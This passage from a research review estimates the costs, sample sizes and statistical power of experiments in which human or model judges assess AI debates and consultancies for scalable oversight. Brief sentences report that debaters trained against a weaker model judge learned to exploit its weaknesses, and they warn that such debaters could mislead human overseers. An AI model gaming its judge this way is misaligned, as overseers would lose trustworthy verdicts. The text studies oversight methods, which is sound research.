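Model judges also let the team test an idea before paying people to try it. The models became less accurate when they saw the arguments without the verified quotations, and they did better with the quotations alone than with both. The team had only been able to predict how much human judges depend on verified quotations.

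Another group can also repeat the experiment exactly if it can still run the same model. Kenton's team included Gemma 7B partly because an open model makes this easier. Human judges learn from the task, so nobody can rerun a study with the same judges in their original state.

A stronger argument is that real oversight may also use model judges, in which case experiments with them would test the kind of system developers will use. Training a model through debate requires a verdict on every practice debate, which is more than people could supply. Irving and colleagues' proposal needs a weaker judge, and that judge could be a model. Carro and colleagues describe 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker model judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

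The main objection to using model judges is that many of these experiments are meant to measure human error. A developer who plans to have people read debates needs to know how often people misread evidence or keep a mistaken belief. Model judges make different errors, and debaters trained to exploit those errors may fail to mislead people, or may mislead them in ways that tests with a model judge would not reveal.

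This objection is weaker if models also do the judging in real oversight, but it still applies. Someone has to decide whether to trust the model judge, and a second model can't settle that if it shares the first one's faults. Model judges are therefore the right subjects for a study of automated oversight, but in a study of human oversight their results are predictions that researchers still have to test on people.

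### Piloting with models and confirming with people

Many teams could use model judges to compare a large number of prompts and question sets, then have people judge only the few comparisons that matter most. OpenAI's prover-verifier study worked roughly this way. A small model checked solutions during training, and people with limited time judged the results.

Screening debates with models can bias the human results. This probably happened in the detective-story study, where people saw only rewritten debates that had already swayed a model. A team could correct for this by also showing people a random sample of the rejected debates. If those debates sway people too, the model judges are a poor filter.

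Researchers can also use a small human sample to correct a large model sample. Suppose models judge 400 questions and people judge 50 of the same questions. The corrected estimate of debate's advantage over consultancy is

*A* = *M*₄₀₀ + (*H*₅₀ − *M*₅₀)

where *M*₄₀₀ is the advantage among model judges on all the questions, and *H*₅₀ and *M*₅₀ are the advantages among people and models on the shared 50. If models show 22 points overall and 20 on the shared questions, and people show ten, the estimate is 22 + (10 − 20) = 12 points.

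This correction is worth making only if debate helps models and people on the same questions. If the advantage from debate varies equally across questions for both, and the two advantages have a correlation of 0.8, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 105 questions judged by people. With a correlation of 0.3, it is only as precise as one from about 37, which is worse than ignoring the models. A team can measure the correlation on the questions that both models and people judged before deciding whether to make the correction.

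Carro and colleagues had people and models judge together in hybrid discussions. They told one of the two models in each discussion to hold a true belief and the other a false one. People's accuracy rose from 54% to 57% after the discussion, which is not significant. The models lost most of the accuracy they had gained from reading the debate.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers use models to imitate particular kinds of people. Carro and colleagues assigned models a general belief and tested how well it carried over to specific questions. Models answered in line with the belief 87% of the time, while people's specific answers matched their own general beliefs only 67% of the time. This greater consistency could make simulated believers look harder to persuade than real ones.

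Adjusting the activations (internal signals) of three small models to match characters such as a nervous flyer did not solve the problem. On its own, this produced the intended false belief in only 34% of cases for Llama and 37% for Qwen, and it made Gemma wrongly answer questions it had previously answered correctly.

Simulated participants are more useful for rehearsing a study than for predicting its results. The software in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* turns a published study into a program that shows participants information and questions and records their answers. Language models stand in for the participants, so researchers can run the whole procedure and analysis before recruiting anyone.

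The tool flags missing, unclear or contradictory details for the researcher to resolve. The 12 social scientists who tried it reviewed 98 of these. They found it useful to try out a study this way before collecting human data, but stressed that simulated results cannot replace human evidence. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that simulated answers change with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

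A rehearsal for a debate study could reveal that the software shows judges the wrong transcript or fails to save their confidence ratings, but it can't show how long people will take. The mock-juror team underestimated that time even after a trial with real people.

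## What a given budget can measure

Rehearsing a study with simulated participants can reveal faults in its software, but not how many human judgments a team should buy. The table shows what the main oversight experiments obtained. "Kept" is the number of people whose judgments the researchers analysed.

| Study | Source of judges | Hourly pay | Started | Kept | Usable judgments | Months of collection |
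|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Surge AI | $20 or more | 10 | 8 | 1,600 | not stated |
| Michael and colleagues | University debate team and researchers | not stated | 19 | 19 | 413 | 7 |
| Khan's team, main test | Pareto.AI | $35 | 30 | 21 | 953 | about 3, with training |
| Code debates, both pilots | Pareto.AI | not stated | 5 | 5 | 40 | not stated |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Prolific | $16 (assumed) | 650 | 68 | 896 | not stated |
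| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Prolific | about £16.80 | 192, plus replacements | 192 | 768 | not stated |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Upwork | about $52 | 109 | 106 | 5,088 | several weeks a person |
| Carro and colleagues | Prolific | £10.40 to £19.63 | about 690 | 507 | 507 | not stated |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | Prolific | $18 (expected) | 400 | 369 | 369 | not stated |

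The Upwork rate assumes that each $17.50 question took 20 minutes. The Upwork experiment collected 12 times as many judgments as the one at New York University, but each freelancer gave 48 judgments, so the raw count may overstate what the experiment could measure.

### Detecting a ten-point gap

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They also usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. To compare two groups of judges by those standards, each group must supply

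*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent judgments, where

- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies in the two conditions;
- 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level;
- 0.84 comes from the 80% power.

Michael and colleagues measured 84% accuracy in human debates and 74% in human consultancies. With these figures, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.01, or about 256 judgments per condition.

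"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" compared 154 debates with 96 consultancies and found a ten-point gap in judge accuracy. If the true gap is ten points, an experiment of that size finds a significant difference slightly less than half the time. Only an observed gap of about ten points or more would be significant, so a team that got a significant result would report a gap at least that large even if the true gap were five. The larger study by Khan et al. (2024) also found a ten-point gap, which makes it less likely that the first result was a lucky overestimate.

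### Many judgments from few people

The 256 judgments must be independent. When one person supplies many of them, researchers multiply the requirement by the design effect,

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of judgments per judge and *r* is how similar one judge's results are to each other. If *r* is 0, a judge's success on one question says nothing about their chances on the next. If *r* is 1, each judge gets everything right or everything wrong.

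Khan's judges gave about 45 test judgments each. With *r* at an assumed 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 44 × 0.05 = 3.2, which raises the requirement from 256 to about 820 judgments per condition, or about 18 judges. Each judge's 45 judgments are then equivalent to about 14 independent ones. Doubling the workload to 90 would raise that to between 16 and 17, and it could not exceed 20 however many judgments each judge gave. Past a certain point, a team gains more by hiring another judge than by giving more questions to the ones it has.

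The right value of *r* depends on the task. In the Upwork experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was four points in one group and six in the other. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points if everyone had a 74% chance of answering each of the 48 questions correctly. The results therefore show no sign of lasting differences in skill, probably because most people followed the model. Skill probably mattered more at New York University, where two researchers judged all 36 of their human debates correctly.

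A team can recover much of the loss by having every judge work in both conditions. An unusually good judge then raises the accuracy of both, so general skill cancels out of the comparison. Suppose half of the similarity among each judge's judgments comes from general skill and half from judges being better suited to one protocol than the other. If each judge divides 45 judgments evenly between the conditions, the requirement falls from 820 judgments per condition to about 390, and the study needs 17 judges instead of 36. Researchers have to rotate the order of the conditions because judges improve with practice.

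### Wages for the comparison

The next table gives the combined cost of both conditions, counting only wages and assuming 20 minutes per judgment. The hourly rates are $16 for the public, the $35 that Khan's team paid, and $111, an average that Mercor advertised to specialists in 2026.

| Aim and design | Judgments | Hours | At $16 | At $35 | At $111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-point gap, all judgments independent | 512 | 171 | $2,700 | $6,000 | $19,000 |
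| Ten-point gap, 45 judgments per judge, each judge in both conditions | 775 | 258 | $4,100 | $9,000 | $29,000 |
| Ten-point gap, 45 judgments per judge, separate judges for each condition | 1,640 | 547 | $8,700 | $19,000 | $61,000 |
| Five-point gap, 45 judgments per judge, separate judges for each condition | 6,030 | 2,010 | $32,000 | $70,000 | $223,000 |

Platform fees, screening and training are extra, as in the cost formula. Prolific's fee for universities would raise $8,700 to about $11,700. If an intermediary keeps 30% to 40% of what the client pays, the $61,000 becomes $87,000 to $101,000. But most debate judges have taken less than 20 minutes, and a team whose judges need ten would pay half as much.

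Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the cost, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Narrowing the gap from 84% versus 74% to 84% versus 79% multiplies the cost by 3.7 rather than four, since results vary a little less when both accuracies are high.

A team can also spend too much if it overestimates the variation between judges. Recchia and colleagues used a simulation to choose a sample of 106 freelancers for their Upwork experiment. The actual variation was so small that 52 would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference and saved about $45,000 in base pay. The extra participants had another use, because the team also wanted records of people's searches to train a model on. But a pilot that measured the spread of scores would have shown how many people the comparison needed.

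### Questions cluster too

Judgments of the same question also tend to be similar. When Recchia and colleagues modelled how strongly freelancers believed in the correct answer, the spread between questions was about three times the spread between people. Precision depends on the square of the spread, so the choice of questions mattered roughly nine times as much as the choice of people.

Using the same questions in both conditions cancels out their general difficulty, just as using the same judges cancels out their general skill. But some questions may still suit debate better than others. If this produces a correlation of 0.05 between judgments of the same question, a study with 47 questions, like Khan's main test, can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about five percentage points, however many judges it hires. With 200 questions, the limit falls to about 2.5 points.

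The following table shows the smallest gap a team could detect with 80% power at each of three participant budgets, assuming it has enough questions.

| Participant budget | One-off crowd judges, $6.50 a judgment | Trained contractors, $25 a judgment | Specialists, $57 a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 11 points | too few judges | too few judges |
| $15,000 | 5 points | 11 points | 17 points |
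| $60,000 | 2 points | 6 points | 9 points |

The crowd price is the lower estimate for the detective study. The contractor price is the wages from the shortened version of Khan's trial plus a one-third fee. The specialist price is 20 minutes per judgment at $111 an hour plus an intermediary's share, and it excludes screening and training. Each contractor or specialist gives 45 judgments, split between the two conditions, so $3,000 pays for about three contractors or one specialist, and $15,000 pays for six specialists.

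A limited set of questions removes much of crowd judges' apparent cost advantage. With 47 questions, the smallest gap a $15,000 study using crowd judges could detect would be seven points, instead of five without the question limit. Spending $60,000 would reduce it only to about six.

Crowd workers are the cheapest judges and the least prepared. A large sample of them gives a precise estimate of how untrained people respond to a debate, but a trained overseer may respond differently.

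### Subgroups, separate effects and "no difference"

Many studies have enough judgments for their main comparison but too few for their more detailed claims. In the study of COVID-19 claims, debate's five-point advantage over consultancy among sceptics was not statistically significant. But a comparison with that sample size would detect a true five-point advantage less than one time in five, so the result is very weak evidence that debate has no advantage among sceptics.

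*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also describes the benefit as greatest for judges who accepted the scientific consensus. Their benefit was about ten points larger than other judges', but even if all 896 sessions were independent, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −2 to 23 points. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal subgroups generally takes four times as many judgments as detecting an average effect of the same size.

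The detective study has a similar problem with its four rhetorical techniques. The estimated shift in verdicts was 7 to 11 points for each technique, close to the 8.6 points for all four together, but the interval for early framing, for instance, runs from −2.4 to 20.4. Only about 80 participants were due to see each technique. The researchers also adjusted for running four tests, so the strictest test needs about 40% more judgments. Detecting an 8.6-point shift for each technique separately would have required roughly 400 people per technique, or about 1,700 in all, and cost around $10,000 instead of $2,400.

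Carro and colleagues planned for at least 200 participants, enough to detect what statisticians call a medium effect. Dividing 200 people among five conditions leaves 40 in each, and a comparison of two groups of 40 can reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. The team collected more than twice as many responses, but with 92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy, it could still reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more between the two. Michael's and Khan's teams found a gap half that size.

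They also compared judges who answered a question about the subject they had just seen debated with judges who answered a related question. Accuracy was 58% in both groups, which they took as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions. But the interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to 13.3 points, so the data are also compatible with a large loss. To rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction, a team would need about 1,700 people per condition, which would cost about $22,000 at $6.50 a judgment.

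### Two budgets from outside oversight research

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, estimated the cost of a study of software that helps large groups deliberate. Nobody has run the study. Its five conditions would be human facilitators, a language model, a combination of the two, and two versions of the combination that each lack one feature. Each condition would have 150 participants, for a total of 750.

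| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 750 hours of participants' time at $12 to $15 | $9,000 to $11,250 |
| Language models and other computing | $200 to $400 |
| Training and pay for human facilitators | $2,000 to $3,000 |
| Total, as rounded in the plan | $11,000 to $15,000 |

These figures leave out Prolific's fee, although the plan recommends Prolific. At the university rate, the fee would add $3,000 to $3,750 and bring the total to between $14,200 and $18,400. The budget also doesn't cover replacing people who drop out.

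The sample size is a more serious problem. Zaghouani calculates that 64 people per condition would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in how strongly participants endorse the group's statement, and 100 a slightly smaller difference in how well the discussion preserves minority views. But each discussion yields only one measurement of whether minority views survive. If ten people took part in each discussion, 150 participants per condition would supply only 15 observations, enough to detect a difference of about one standard deviation. Getting 100 discussions per condition would take 5,000 people in total and at least $60,000 in pay. The same calculation applies to any experiment in which judges deliberate in groups.

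The total also excludes the researchers' own time. Zaghouani considers the total feasible for a standard research grant, and it probably is, but two months of a $90,000 salary would add $15,000.

The mock-juror study by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people on a budget of $3,000. Paying them $10 each and covering Prolific's fee cost $2,667, which left $250 for bonuses and $83 for the fee on those bonuses. A seed grant from an AI institute at the University of Maryland and a fellowship from the National Institute of Justice supported the research.

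The sessions overran, and the team could not correct the pay afterwards because Prolific does not let researchers raise the base payment once the hourly rate is above its recommended minimum, which was $12. If the researchers had known that the median session would take 48 minutes, they could have kept to their target of $15 an hour by recruiting about 168 people, which would have widened their intervals by about 9%. Their pilot had only 12 participants, too few to measure the median time precisely. A team with a fixed budget could recruit in batches and set the payment for each batch from the times in the previous one.

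Nguyen and colleagues found that 36% of participants assigned some of the fault to the AI system, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 43%. That is precise enough for a description, but if the researchers had split the same people into two groups to compare two ways of presenting a case, they could have reliably detected only gaps of about 20 points or more.

The estimate of how much learning a legal rule changes a juror's findings was more precise. Across four rules, the average change in favour of the victim was 3.9 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.6. The interval is narrow probably because few jurors crossed the threshold that each rule sets, so there was little variation in the changes. For each rule on its own, the interval included zero.

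### What an extra $10,000 would buy

Asking what a team could do with another $10,000 is a simple way to tell whether money was holding its study back.

The money would have paid for about 1,650 more judges in the detective study, enough to measure each rhetorical technique separately. But more judges would not make up for having only four stories, so some of the money would have been better spent on new stories and the staff time to prepare them. Staff time also limits studies that check responses by hand, as Carro and colleagues did. Checking 1,500 extra responses would take 125 hours, assuming five minutes each.

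Khan's team could have bought another 1,100 to 1,700 judgments, but it had almost run out of suitable questions, so a larger dataset would have helped more.

At the estimated $32 to $64 a session, Michael and colleagues could have held between 150 and 310 more sessions. At the pace of their study, these would have taken another three to five months, during which a researcher on $90,000 a year would have cost at least $22,500. Staff time and scheduling therefore limited the study more than the students' wages did.

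For the Upwork experiment, another $10,000 would have added only about 12 freelancers to a sample that was already larger than necessary. At the earlier estimate of $48 per expert-checked medical answer, the same amount would have paid for about 200 more questions. That would have been a much better use of the money, because questions varied much more than people did.

In a study with specialist judges, $10,000 buys about 175 judgments from four people. The comparison with each judge in both conditions needs about 17 specialists, who would cost $29,000 in wages, or perhaps $45,000 including an intermediary's share. A university team can avoid the intermediary by recruiting directly. Recruiting 45 scientists by email took seven months in the study of AI reviewers, and at that pace finding 17 would take two to three months. Money is the main obstacle for common kinds of expertise. In a field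 with only a few dozen qualified people, the team may not find 17 who are free and willing, even with a larger budget, and would then have fewer judges and a less precise answer.
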